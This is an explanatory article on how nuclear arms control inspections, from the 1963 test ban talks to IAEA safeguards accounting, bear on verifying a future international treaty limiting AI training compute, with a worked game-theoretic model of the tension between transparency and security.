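# Nuclear inspections as a precedent for verifying an AI treaty: access, secrecy and collateral intelligence

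## What do weapons inspectors check, and what else do they see?

In an arms control inspection, outside officials visit a country to check whether it is keeping a promise about its weapons. Inspectors have counted missiles at American and Soviet bases, and they measure uranium and plutonium at civilian nuclear plants around the world. Researchers now ask whether similar inspections could enforce an international agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The difficulty in both fields is that an inspector who enters a site to check one thing also sees other things, and the inspected country may fear how a rival would use that information.

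That fear helped shape the first treaty on the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. In early 1963 the two governments and Britain were negotiating a ban on all nuclear test explosions. Seismometers of the time could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union. He thought American intelligence might explain as many as half of them, as CIA director John McCone noted that February in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Washington wanted the right to send people to inspect the others.

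The Soviet Union and the West could not agree on how many inspections to allow. President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, set out the positions in a joint letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on 15 April 1963 (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). The Soviet Union had proposed three inspections a year, while the West was asking for seven, down from about twenty. Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding in a private conversation held without an interpreter. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered between two and four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten.

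*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on arms control and AI, points out that three and seven were both political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept, not figures derived from seismology. On Foster's estimates, at least twenty events a year would have stayed doubtful, so seven visits would have covered about a third of them at best, and three about one in seven. Inspection on that scale could make cheating risky but could not rule it out. Foster's staff thought the Soviet Union could probably hide one small test, or a few, but not a series long enough to be useful.

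Khrushchev often maintained that three visits were enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department historians' *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage on the way to a site. The inspectors would need only to satisfy themselves that they had reached the right place, and to move freely within a limited area there. Kennedy acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might come from the same spot as a "highly sensitive defense installation". He called this a real problem and hoped the two sides could work out an arrangement, but he did not propose one.

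By the summer the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would not accept even one inspection. Harriman repeated that the United States had no thought of espionage. According to Harriman's report to Washington, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev replied that this reminded him of a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, but Khrushchev said it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. He was still willing to have "black boxes", automatic seismic stations, on Soviet soil. These would record only tremors, whereas inspectors could also see whatever was around them.

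The treaty that the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where violations could be detected without inspectors. It left out underground tests, which continued for three more decades (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*). Fear of spying was not the only reason for leaving them out. The April letter shows that the sides also disagreed about how an inspection should work, and about whether to settle the procedure or the number of inspections first. Macmillan had privately suggested to Kennedy in March that they might settle at around five inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their correspondence. In the US government, McCone worried that a full ban would stop improvements to US weapons with no guarantee that the Soviet Union would stop too. Kennedy won his generals' support for the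 narrower treaty by promising them a vigorous programme of underground tests. Khrushchev gave espionage as his reason, but it is impossible to know whether he would have signed a full ban if someone had found a way to prevent inspectors from spying.

Verification means judging from evidence whether a state is keeping an agreement. Monitoring means gathering that evidence, whether by inspectors, satellites or seismometers. Collateral intelligence is information that inspections reveal about matters the agreement does not cover. Suppose a treaty bans one type of missile, and an inspector enters a military base to confirm that none is there. She opens the sheds, finds no missile and reports that the state is complying. She has also learned where the fuel and ammunition are, how thick the walls are and which gate has the fewest guards. None of this concerns the treaty, but it would help anyone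 who wanted to attack the base. She learns it even if she is not a spy, because she has to walk past the rest of the base to search the sheds. The host, meaning the state or operator whose site she visits, cannot check what she remembers or whom she tells.

### The three kinds of nuclear agreement

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sorts nuclear agreements into three groups: those that stop weapons from spreading to new states, those that limit the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and those that ban tests. The groups differ in who inspects, and therefore in who might gain collateral intelligence.

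Nonproliferation agreements commit states without nuclear weapons never to acquire them. The most important is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets five states keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member may run reactors for electricity or research but must accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each of these states has to conclude an agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). The state declares what it has, and the agency's inspectors, who are international civil servants, check the declaration by measurement and surveillance. This system is called safeguards. It concentrates on uranium and plutonium because,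 in Baker's account, obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both metals are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

The arms limitation treaties capped or abolished certain types of missiles, bombers and warheads in the American and Soviet arsenals. The two rivals monitored each other directly, without an international body. The agreements of 1972 relied entirely on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other intelligence tools. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, introduced inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* describes how thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched what came out of the gate, while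 Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Anything these inspectors noticed in passing could go straight to the government most likely to use it. Both governments accepted that, and in 1991 they signed a broader treaty on long-range weapons, START I, with a 74-page protocol on inspections. By April 2026, Mayhew and colleagues note, the last nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow had expired with nothing to replace it.

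Test bans forbid nuclear explosions, either in certain places or altogether, and states have monitored them mostly from a distance. Under the 1963 treaty, each party used its own sensors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, completed in 1996, extends the ban underground and has an international network of 337 facilities that detect the vibrations, sounds and airborne particles of an explosion. It also provides for the on-site inspections that Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on. Those inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, and several of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so.

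The same division between inspection by rivals and inspection by institutions appears in a study by Andersson Sundén and colleagues of 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties among many states, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. Two governments can organise mutual visits, but the number of pairs soon becomes unmanageable as more states join. An accused state also finds it harder to dismiss a finding as political when it comes from a neutral body.

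The IAEA's operation is large and mostly routine. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states in 2025. It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. For 2024 the IAEA counted more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations where its inspectors had worked, or a little over two activities per site. The year before, inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at such places, according to NEI Magazine, or between four and five days per activity. Governments that would never let a rival's officers move freely through their industrial sites have admitted these inspectors year after year, under rules that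 restrict where they go and what they may pass on.

### What an AI treaty might limit

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A program sets the weights in a long computation called a training run. It gives the model examples, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. People in the field call the amount of calculation "compute". The biggest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips are in a data centre, which is one or more buildings with a heavy power supply, cooling equipment and a network fast enough for the chips to work on one task together.

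Most proposals for an AI treaty begin with compute. A treaty might cap the amount that anyone could use to train a new model. Daley considers a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a set amount of compute in advance and let the other monitor it. Both could keep building larger models, but neither could surprise the other by doing so. Baker's examples concern what happens during training. One rule would stop the training of a large model once its skill at cyberattack reached a certain score on an agreed test. Another would require developers to train the models in autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. An inspector could perhaps check a cap or a declaration by finding out how much the chips had computed, but checking Baker's rules would require some knowledge of what they had computed, which is much closer to what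 a company or an army wants to hide.

Treaty designers focus on compute for some of the same reasons that the founders of nuclear safeguards focused on uranium. A large training run needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide completely, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished. But it is harder to tell what the chips are being used for. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and chips do this in the same way whether the numbers stand for X-ray images, customer questions or intercepted messages. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. According to Daley, a single installation may be used for permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, but an inspector can weigh the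 plutonium. A rack of chips looks the same whatever it is doing, so an inspector who wants to know more has to ask for records of its use, its network traffic or the training workload itself. This information may also show which sites do secret work for the state and how a company builds its best product.

No binding international limit on AI development appears to exist. On 23 September 2026 the United Nations Security Council met to discuss AI and international security, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, briefed its members. Five days later *AI needs trust*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, still treated an agreement to slow the most advanced AI as something governments had yet to make. It identified the main obstacle as each state's inability to confirm that the others were complying. Researchers who design inspections for such a treaty are equally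 cautious about its prospects. Daley assumes, without claiming to have shown, that Washington and Beijing would both value early warning of the other's progress, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside whether a treaty is politically achievable. Existing cooperation is much more modest. Australia, for instance, has a memorandum of understanding with the AI company Anthropic that commits the company to joint safety evaluations with the country's AI Safety Institute, in conjunction with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. The Australian institute is an advisory body with no explicit mandate to verify anything.

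## Why can fear of spying block an agreement both sides would gain from?

Governments that distrust each other but would both gain from limiting their weapons seldom open their sites to each other's inspection, although in principle they could. Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat this as a puzzle in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, although in theory they could have negotiated the same outcomes without the expense.

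In Coe and Vaynman's view, the obstacle to agreement is that monitoring open enough to show compliance may also expose a state to attack or to being outarmed. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. They think this cannot be the whole answer, because each state could give the other enough access to notice cheating at once and respond, so neither would have to trust the other.

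### A model with two states

Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of a dispute between state A, which monitors, and state B, which might arm. What they dispute is worth 1 unit in each period, and each period A offers B a share of it. Both states care less about later periods, so a unit in the next period is worth δ today, where δ is less than 1. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in arms.

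An attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is obvious to both sides, and A then has to offer B more to avoid a conflict. If the attempt fails, A may still detect it, and is more likely to if B admits inspectors than if B stays closed and A has only its own spies and satellites. A never receives a false alarm.

Either side can end the bargaining. B can reject the offer, and A can take a "costly action", such as an invasion, an air strike, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms build-up of its own. B does better in the resulting conflict if it has already armed. A does at least as well when B is open as when B is closed, and may do better because inspections may have shown A where to strike.

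Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that B stays closed even though A already knows it is arming. Staying closed no longer hides B's intentions, but it still stops A from improving its prospects in a conflict.

In a deal, A offers B a larger share in return for not arming, and withdraws the extra if it catches B cheating. The transparency requirement is that B must be open enough for the risk of being caught to deter it from cheating. The security requirement is that this openness must not help A so much that A would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep rewarding B. If deterring cheating takes more openness than B can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both sides would gain from one they could rely on.

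### The inequalities and a worked case

Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3 puts the two requirements in mathematical form. With simpler letters than theirs, a deal with B open to monitoring exists if and only if both of these hold:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)Q] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The table defines the letters and gives their values in an invented example. In this example, B can expect 3 from a conflict if it has not armed, and A can expect 4 while B is closed.

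| Letter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Present worth of one unit in the next period | 0.9 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.2 |
| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects a failed attempt while B is open | To be found |
| N | B's value from conflict once it has armed | 8 |
| Q | B's value if there is no deal | 3 |
| P | B's value after A has caught it cheating | 3 |
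| W | A's value from conflict while B is open | Rises with openness |
| S | Surplus: what the deal is worth to both, beyond what they would get if A punished B | 1.05 |

In the first inequality, the right side is what B expects to gain from one secret attempt. The left side is what B expects to lose, which is the surplus multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the attempt succeeds or because A detects a failed one. The second inequality compares the total value the two sides could share with what they could get by leaving the deal. A could attack while B is open, and B could shut out the inspectors and arm. If those two options are together worth more than the total, no division of the total will keep both sides in the deal.

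The total in the example is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Without a deal, B keeps trying to arm until it succeeds, at an expected cost of 0.2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.05. A offers B just enough to give it 3, the amount B could get by fighting, and keeps the remaining 5.95. A could get only 4 from a conflict, so A tolerates the arming. A deal would save the 1.05, and A can reward B from that surplus.

One secret attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 3) − 0.2 = 0.25 to B. To deter it, 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 1.05 must be at least 0.25, so τ must be at least about 0.18. If A's satellites would detect only 10% of failed attempts, a deal requires B to open up enough to raise that rate to about 18%.

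The second inequality sets the ceiling on A's conflict value. If B shuts out the inspectors and arms, it can expect −0.2 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3), or 2.95. Subtracting this and the 1 unit already divided in the current period from 10 leaves 6.05. A can attack only in the next period, so the ceiling is 6.05/0.9, or about 6.72.

Whether B can open far enough depends on how quickly openness raises A's conflict value. In a mild case, each extra percentage point of detection adds 0.01 to that value. Perfect detection would raise it only from 4 to 4.9, and any detection rate of 18% or more would support a deal. In a steep case, each point adds 0.5 until A's value levels off at 6.9, while B's own conflict value stays at 3. A's value passes 6.72 at a detection rate of about 15%, so inspections good enough to reach 18% would be unsafe for B. There is therefore no deal, and B spends the 1.05 on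 arms.

A's floor can also rise once its conflict value passes 5.95. A would then respond to cheating by attacking, and it would want at least as much from the deal as it could get from an attack. That leaves less to reward B with. If A's conflict value were 6.5, the surplus would shrink to 0.5 and A would have to detect about 51% of failed attempts instead of 18%.

If inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, a deal would always be possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat. Suppose B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, A would learn immediately if B cheated, and would respond no more slowly than it would have without a treaty. A would lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save money for as long as the deal lasted.

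Coe and Vaynman simplify their model by assuming that inspections cost nothing to run, that B is either open or closed, and that only B can arm. In the appendix, they let both states arm and monitor each other, and find that a trade-off too severe for even one of them prevents a deal.

Fear of spying is a bigger obstacle when inspections have to be more intrusive and when other secrets are nearby. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow to produce material for a bomb, so inspectors can monitor them without visiting the country's military bases. Turning the material into a weapon is quick and takes place on a small scale. It could happen at many military sites and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so a ban on this step alone would require inspections in far more sensitive places. A treaty that allows a hundred warheads also needs less monitoring than one that allows none,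 because a few hidden warheads would change the balance less.

### What governments feared inspectors would learn

American intelligence analysts described the problem in 1951, when they considered a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to count each other's armed forces and weapons. In the CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, they assumed that Moscow would join in bad faith and asked which side would learn more. They expected both sides to pick up "collateral" information about the quality of weapons, the standard of training and the state of the economy, among other things. Coe and Vaynman quote their view that the United States would gain more of this information because Soviet society was so closed. On atomic research, however, the analysts thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspections.

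The CIA therefore recommended that inspectors count weapons and record their types and sizes, but not examine how they worked. Inspectors would not have access to research, manufacturing methods or the details of new weapons. Both countries would carry out each step at the same time, starting with the least sensitive information. The analysts accepted that the United States would learn less under these restrictions, and they doubted that the restrictions would work in practice. Because the plan was hypothetical, the advice shows how officials thought but not whether fear of spying ever stopped a treaty.

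The conferences between the two world wars are a better test, because the same governments discussed several kinds of weapon and agreed to limit only some of them. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and restrained naval competition until the mid-1930s. The treaties did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. Spies could not detect a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think that mattered.

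Armies and air forces were much harder to monitor from outside. Conscription gave a country large numbers of trained men it could call up in an emergency, and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have helped, and Britain and France both thought the Allies' on-site supervision of Germany's disarmament after the First World War had worked. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement on land or air forces.

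Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how weak it was. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States also worried about what Japanese inspectors might learn about its defences in the Philippines. No agreement on land or air forces followed.

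Coe and Vaynman count both outcomes as support for their theory. The American worry fits the model closely, since Japan might have used the information in a war. The British case fits less directly, because the harm would have come from an ally losing confidence, which the model does not include. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help France if Germany attacked, and ministers feared that France would see that the promise was worthless.

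The two also examine Iraq's obstruction of United Nations inspectors after 1991 and the Cold War arms race. These cases and the interwar rivalries together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. That figure includes all the spending in rivalries where fear of inspection appeared, and some of it would surely have continued even if inspections had been perfectly safe.

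### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces much of the difficulty to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, a close look reveals more about everything else. In the model, low distinguishability raises the minimum level of openness, and high integration makes A's conflict value climb faster.

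They applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for a treaty. | Warships, aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology, biotechnology before 1953. States may accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities. | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones. Worst prospects. |

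Soviet military missiles became easier to tell apart from civilian space rockets between 1964 and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and asked to inspect both military rockets and the civilian ones that launched satellites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, while the military had put its missiles in underground silos. US intelligence analysts easily told the two apart in a 1971 estimate. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in an agreement.

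Coe and Vaynman attribute the same change to the arrival of spy satellites, which made inspectors unnecessary. They point out that satellites could see launchers but not missiles, and that SALT I limited silos and submarines, whereas the failed freeze would have limited missiles. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 but could not tell what they were for. Both the satellites and the rockets changed during the 1960s, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

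Biotechnology became harder to control as it spread. Many microbes that can serve as weapons also have peaceful uses, so military and peaceful work have always been hard to tell apart, but biotechnology had few applications until about 1953. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 avoided the problem by banning only the use of biological weapons in war, which other states could observe on the battlefield, and placing no limits on laboratories. After the rise of molecular biology, the same methods and equipment became common in medicine and industry. States still signed a convention banning the weapons themselves, but it had serious verification problems. Even after the discovery of a huge Soviet weapons programme, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological attack, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite.

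Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology has many uses and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Among the five technologies in this zone, they found only one agreement, the biological convention, and they treat its weakness as support for their theory. This makes the theory rather hard to refute, since a missing treaty and a weak one both count in its favour.

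Civilian nuclear technology is equally hard to distinguish from military, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. But nuclear technology has few uses and is often separate from other military and industrial sites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could therefore accept IAEA inspectors at modest risk. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union might use inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention any danger to the rest of their defences.

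They expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian systems will probably look alike, and that inspectors would need access to their inner workings to tell them apart, which could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments might do better to restrict how states use such technologies than to limit the technologies themselves, although a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done. Their data offer limited support for a forecast about AI. They left out components such as microprocessors and enabling technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They also had in mind inspections of algorithms, whereas a treaty that limited the amount of computing would give inspectors something easier to count.

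### Other reasons to refuse a treaty

Earlier scholars knew that fear of espionage sometimes held up negotiations, but many thought domestic politics was the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely the other side is to cheat and how much it would matter. If inspections were harmless, a government could satisfy its hawks by demanding as many as they wanted. This would work for hawks who worry about undetected cheating, but not for those who oppose the limit itself. Kennedy won over his generals in 1963 by promising more underground tests, and it is not obvious that better inspections would have had the same effect.

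Another explanation is that states want to be stronger than their rivals, so they have no interest in a balance. Historians have found that beliefs about nuclear superiority influenced American policy, and that Washington preferred to limit the weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. A treaty could lock in an unequal balance if the weaker side received something in return. In practice, the weaker side may not agree. The freeze of 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave it a further reason to reject the proposal.

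A third possibility is that interwar governments limited weapons suited to attack and kept those suited to defence. Coe and Vaynman found little sign of this in the official records. Each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

They also report evidence that complicates their account. American officials sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have accepted at home, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and give them the "moral high ground". A US government paper of 1963 concluded that Moscow mainly feared giving away military targets, but added that Soviet leaders had a "fundamental objection" to any authority on their territory that they did not control. That objection would have applied even to an inspector who passed on no secrets. Governments had several reasons for what they said about spying, so the fact that they cited it when refusing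 inspections is weak evidence that it was the decisive fear.

### Why uncertainty may help

Vaynman has also studied when governments will accept the risks of inspection, a question she first took up in her 2014 doctoral dissertation. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that political upheaval in a rival state, such as a change of leader or public unrest, makes an arms control agreement more likely because it leaves other governments less sure of what the rival will do.

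The effect of growing uncertainty about a rival depends on what a government believed before. A government that is almost certain its rival would cheat sees no point in negotiating. If it becomes less sure, an agreement may be worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring in case the old suspicion was right. A government that trusted its rival may have relied on an informal understanding. When it begins to have doubts, it wants a written agreement, but simple reports from each side may be enough to reassure it. Vaynman tests the argument on about 225 agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

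One of Vaynman's main examples is the INF Treaty of 1987. That September, American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate, while Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret President Ronald Reagan's political troubles at home. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped make the treaty possible. In their earlier article, she and Coe had attributed the treaty to new inspection procedures that revealed less information. The explanations are compatible, since doubt could have made each government willing to try inspections and the new procedures could have made them safe enough.

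But the book gives beliefs a role that the model leaves out. In the model, A knows exactly how much B would gain by cheating, and enough monitoring makes B's intentions irrelevant. The book argues that monitoring has drawbacks, including the exposure of secrets, and that a government's view of its rival determines whether it will accept them. A new leader in Moscow could change how much Washington was prepared to reveal in return for access to a missile factory, even though an inspector would see the same things there.

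## How does the IAEA check declared nuclear plants without learning their secrets?

Inspectors of civilian nuclear plants spend most of their time checking the state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium. They count, weigh and sample the material. They can do most of this without learning how the plant's equipment works, which is what its owners usually want to keep secret. Governments settled on this approach around 1970, when countries with growing nuclear industries were deciding whether to accept the NPT.

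### Industrial secrets and the NPT

The IAEA already had inspection rules while governments were negotiating the treaty. The rules date from 1965, were extended in 1966 and 1968, and are known as INFCIRC/66 after the circular that contains them, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. They covered particular plants and materials, such as a reactor that one country had supplied to another on condition that the buyer not use it for military purposes. The more nuclear material a reactor held or could produce, the more often inspectors could visit. A small reactor might have one routine inspection a year, while inspectors had a right of access to the largest at all times.

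The NPT went much further, because it required inspections of all peaceful nuclear work in member states without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan feared that this would put their companies at a disadvantage. Inspections would cost money and might expose trade secrets, and American competitors would have neither problem.

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised that the United States would accept IAEA inspections at all its nuclear plants except those that mattered to national security. He wanted to show that inspections would not hurt a company's business, and his promise was critical in persuading West Germany and Japan to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty did not require the United States to accept inspections, and inspecting an American power station could not show that the country had stopped making bombs, since it was free to make them elsewhere.

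The United States did not sign an agreement allowing IAEA inspections until 1977, and it took effect at the end of 1980. Washington gives the agency a list of eligible plants, and the agency chooses which to inspect. All American companies with plants on the list therefore risk inspection, but only those whose plants are chosen bear the cost and expose their operations to inspectors.

Johnson's offer did nothing about the West German fear of Soviet spies among the inspectors. Governments dealt with that problem in a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which an IAEA committee open to all member states negotiated between June 1970 and March 1971. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a compromise between governments that disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be. All safeguards agreements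 that the NPT requires follow this model. INFCIRC/153 covers far more plants than INFCIRC/66 did, but it gives inspectors less freedom inside each one.

### Balancing the accounts

Under INFCIRC/153, the state and the agency divide each plant into "material balance areas". These are areas small enough for the operator to measure everything that enters, leaves or stays there. From time to time the operator takes stock, and the inspectors check the result against the records:

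material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A hypothetical plant makes reactor fuel from uranium containing 4% uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The plant starts the year with 400 kg of uranium-235, receives 2,000 kg more and ships 1,900 kg, so by its records 500 kg should remain. The operator measures the stock and finds only 488 kg. The 12 kg difference is called the material unaccounted for.

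Someone may have stolen the 12 kg, but it could also be dust in the ventilation, uranium stuck in the pipes or a measurement error. Whether it matters depends on how much a state would need for a bomb. The IAEA calls this amount a "significant quantity", and it also sets a time within which it aims to detect the loss of that much material. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, give the figures for uranium:

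| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium (less than 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |

At 4% enrichment, nearly two tonnes of uranium contain 75 kg of uranium-235. The agency allows itself a year to notice such a loss because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a bomb. Its estimates of how long a state would need to convert diverted material exclude the time to transport it or assemble the weapon, according to the IAEA definition quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency uses the detection times to decide how often to inspect, but they are goals, and a state may still hide a loss for longer.

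The missing 12 kg is well below 75 kg. If the unexplained differences at an enrichment plant approach 75 kg, the inspectors may remeasure the containers and look for uranium left in the equipment. If the differences persist, the agency can report an anomaly to its Board of Governors, made up of representatives of member governments.

Accounts are less useful at very large plants, because the same percentage error covers more material. If the measurements in the example could be wrong by 0.5% of the year's receipts, the error would be up to 10 kg, too little to hide the loss of a significant quantity. At a plant ten times the size, it would be up to 100 kg, and a thief could take 75 kg without the accounts clearly showing a loss. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the agency to state both how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate its figures are.

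Seals and cameras help fill this gap. Once inspectors have measured a container, they can attach a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it since. A camera can record whether anyone moves or swaps containers between visits. Inspectors also choose containers at random instead of measuring every one. At enrichment plants they check enough of the incoming cylinders for a 50% chance of detection, as Durst and colleagues explain. Once a year they verify the whole stock more thoroughly, which can take ten inspectors five working days at a big plant.

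Inspectors can do this work without going everywhere in a plant. The state gives the agency a description of the plant's design, and the two sides use it to agree on "strategic points", the places where inspectors can gather all the information they need for safeguards, and no more. In routine inspections, they may visit only these points and read the accounting and operating records. If one step of the process is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a separate balance area around it. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves the area without watching the step itself.

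### Protections for the host

INFCIRC/153 limits what the IAEA may ask for and what it may do with the answers. The agency can require only the minimum of information it needs. If the state considers a design drawing especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study it at the plant and leave it there. The agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may not pass on what it learns to any other state, organisation or person. It can give specific information to the Board of Governors if its safeguards work requires this. Since governments sit on the Board, some details of a country's nuclear programme can still reach its rivals. (A later section describes how the agency stores and guards its information.)

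The state can also refuse individual inspectors. The IAEA must send it each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. It can withdraw its consent later, and the text does not require it to give a reason. West Germany could therefore keep out every Soviet inspector without proving that any was a spy. If a state refuses so many inspectors that inspections become difficult, the agency's director general can refer the matter to the Board.

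Inspectors must usually give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week's notice before visiting most others. The agency may make some routine visits, chosen at random, without notice. Officials of the host state can accompany the inspectors but must not delay them, and the inspectors may not operate any equipment.

Inspectors can also spend only a limited number of days at each plant each year. The limit for a reactor is 50 person-days. For a plant that handles only uranium enriched to 5% or less, it is 100 person-days plus 0.4 for each "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to bomb grade. The number of effective kilograms is the uranium's weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. The fuel plant in the example ships 47,500 kg of 4%-enriched uranium a year, or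 76 effective kilograms (47,500 × 0.04²), so its limit is about 130 person-days (100 + 0.4 × 76). The agency must stay below the limit if fewer inspections would be enough.

All these rules limit how inspectors check nuclear material, but paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for some military uses. The NPT bans states from acquiring nuclear weapons but allows nuclear-powered submarines, which use uranium as reactor fuel rather than as an explosive. Navies keep their reactor designs secret, so inspectors could not easily track the uranium on board.

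A state that wants to use paragraph 14 to exempt nuclear material from safeguards during a military activity must tell the IAEA what the activity is. It must also make clear that it will not use the material for explosives, and show that it has not already promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes. The state and the agency then agree on how long, or under what circumstances, the exemption will last. The state must keep the agency informed of the total amount and composition of the exempt material. The agency does not approve the military activity or learn anything classified about it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

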